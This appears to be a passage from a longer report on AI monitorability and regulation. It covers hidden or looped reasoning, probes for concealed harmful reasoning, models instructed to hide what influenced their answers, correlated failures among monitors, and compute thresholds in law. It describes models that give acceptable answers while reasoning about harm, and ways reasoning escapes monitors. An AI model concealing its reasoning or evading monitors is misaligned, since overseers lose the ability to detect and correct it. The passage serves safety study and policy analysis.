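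Models that reason without words are the hardest case. The models studied in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) feed their internal numbers back into themselves instead of writing out steps. On arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected steps for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers. They had much less success when the answer was wrong, which is when a safety researcher would most want to know what happened. On logic puzzles, the models hardly needed the hidden steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds a reason for caution, because patterns that researchers had taken for hidden reasoning also appeared in similar models without the feedback, and even in untrained ones.

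A probe can sometimes detect bad reasoning without translating it. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, to reason about harmful actions while giving acceptable answers. A probe that read the first hidden step identified this reasoning with 89 percent accuracy. By the sixth and final step, accuracy had fallen to 58 percent, not much better than guessing, so a monitor that looked only at the end would have missed most of it. Nobody knows whether a large model that developed such reasoning without being trained to do so would be as easy to catch.

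Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and hidden reasoning by giving models with about a billion parameters a hint at the answer and testing whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on it. The type of task and access to the model's internal activity mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. Probes, which read that activity, worked fairly consistently for both kinds of model. In arithmetic, monitors that read text could do about as well, using either the model's written steps or, after extra training, hidden steps translated into words. In question answering, the translations did not close the gap. A developer could therefore still monitor a model with hidden reasoning, but an outside auditor who sees only its answers would be much less able to.

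The evidence on whether looped transformers are harder to monitor is mixed, so the reaction to Astra is hard to judge. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in a small open model and told it to conceal what had influenced its answers. On logic problems, going from four loops to eight cut the monitor's score from 78 to 42 percent. Scores also fell in science and engineering, but changed little on the other five tasks. Looped models in general were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

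Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's results, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write down. In November, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers reported some support for both explanations in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better, or if they have certain architectural changes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. If they are right, keeping the standard transformer would only delay the problem.

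The tools have carried over better than one might expect, given how different the mechanisms are. Two likely reasons are that Mamba, RWKV and the diffusion models all keep something like the residual stream and that they all learned from human writing. Byrnes's proposed brain-like algorithm, which would learn mostly from experience, might share neither trait. So these tests are good evidence about relatives of today's language models but weak evidence about the designs that would worry Byrnes most.

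### Whether variety protects people

Some people think variety itself offers protection. If every important AI system descends from one model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once, much as one disease can destroy a country's potatoes when farmers all grow the same kind. Systems with different origins might fail at different times, catch one another's mistakes and find it harder to cooperate against their owners. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one participant argued that societies survive bad organisations partly because the people in them have many different aims, and because competitors replace the organisations that fail. Another asked whether a world run by AI would have that diversity, and it probably would not if the AIs were all copies of one model.

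This helps more when the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a laboratory uses three monitors, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of dangerous actions get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share, about 5 percent get past all three, fifty times as many. Adding more monitors with the same weakness would hardly lower that figure.

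Language models seem to share many weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. A plausible cause is that most developers train on much the same public text.

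Safety tests have had similar results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families and found large differences in how well they resisted attempts to get round their safeguards. Yet the same few methods worked best against recent models, whatever their size or architecture. Variety helped somewhat, because an attacker would fail more often against some families than others, but it didn't remove the main weaknesses. The 2026 break-ins also suggest that variety doesn't prevent shared problems, since models from four rival companies entered real systems during tests.

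Architectures that fail in different ways are better checks on each other than those that fail in the same ways, but researchers have to learn more about each one separately. When architectures share failures, a fix for one will probably help the others. Bosco and Srinivasan's transferable detector is encouraging for reusing safety methods, but the similarity that makes it work also suggests that the models are less independent than their designs imply. Anyone who wants systems that check each other may need to vary their training data and goals as well as their architectures.

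### What compute thresholds can catch

Regulators can't inspect every model, so several laws use training compute to determine which ones get closer oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

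Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on which tests a model has passed. It also works for any architecture, at least in the sense that anyone can count the operations. As long as progress came mainly from larger transformers, compute was also a reasonable guide to ability. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was just above the European threshold.

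With an efficient new design, training compute would no longer be a reliable guide to capability. Byrnes's guess for a human-level system, 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is 500 times below the European threshold. Ordinary progress could have the same effect more slowly. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 2 × 10^22 in less than three years. At the older estimate of 2.7-fold a year, the same reduction would take about six years. A fixed threshold would then exclude systems as capable as those it was meant to cover.

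Mass experiment creates another regulatory gap, because the European threshold applies to the training of each model. A search with 5,000 trials of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each would use 10^26 FLOP altogether, but none of the models would come near the threshold. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore find a dangerous design, and perhaps use it for its own research, before the strictest rules applied.

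Lawmakers partly anticipated this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results or number of users. But officials can designate a model only if they know it exists. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Hooker, whose essay on hardware was described earlier, argued that year that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well.

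One alternative is to regulate developers instead of models. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed special duties for companies that spend very large amounts on AI research. This would cover a large search even if each trial was small, as well as models that a company used only internally. Counting all the compute a developer uses for experiments would have a similar effect. Regulators could also base rules on the abilities a model shows in tests, as the companies' own safety policies do, but they could then act only after somebody had trained and tested the model.

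| What triggers the rules | A large search at a big company | An efficient design from a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one model | Misses small trials | Misses it |
| The developer's total compute or research spending | Covers it | Misses it |
| Tested abilities | Covers the designs the company tests | Covers it only if somebody tests it |

Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. Rules based on spending could require large laboratories to test the finalists of every search, and ability tests could then be used to identify which designs need stronger protections. Regulators could also require a report when a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor, which would make Korbak and colleagues' voluntary advice mandatory. Regulators would still miss a small group that kept its work secret.

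### Few laboratories or many hands

The number of architectures matters less for regulation than the number of groups that can build them. If five companies each explored a thousand designs, officials would know whom to question, and the companies could agree on common tests and warn one another about new kinds of failure. Safety researchers would have a lot of work adapting their tools, but the companies could afford it. The main danger would be secrecy, because the companies might never share what they learned.

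If thousands of groups could each build a powerful system, more people would see the early failures and fewer of them would stay secret. But every group would have to heed the warnings, and publishing a fix would not ensure that every group used it. Suppose each group independently has a 2 percent chance per year of ignoring a serious warning. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10 percent with five groups and 98 percent with 200.

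The cost of a full-size trial will probably determine which of these scenarios occurs. If a trial has to be as large as GPT-4, with nearly $8 million in hardware, only rich companies and governments will run broad searches, and rules based on spending could cover most of them. If Byrnes is right and a trial needs about $8,000 in hardware, universities and small companies could run searches too. Even if a large company found the design first, its rivals might need only a short description to reproduce it. Regulators would then have a brief period, while few people knew the method, to decide who should learn it and to help others prepare.
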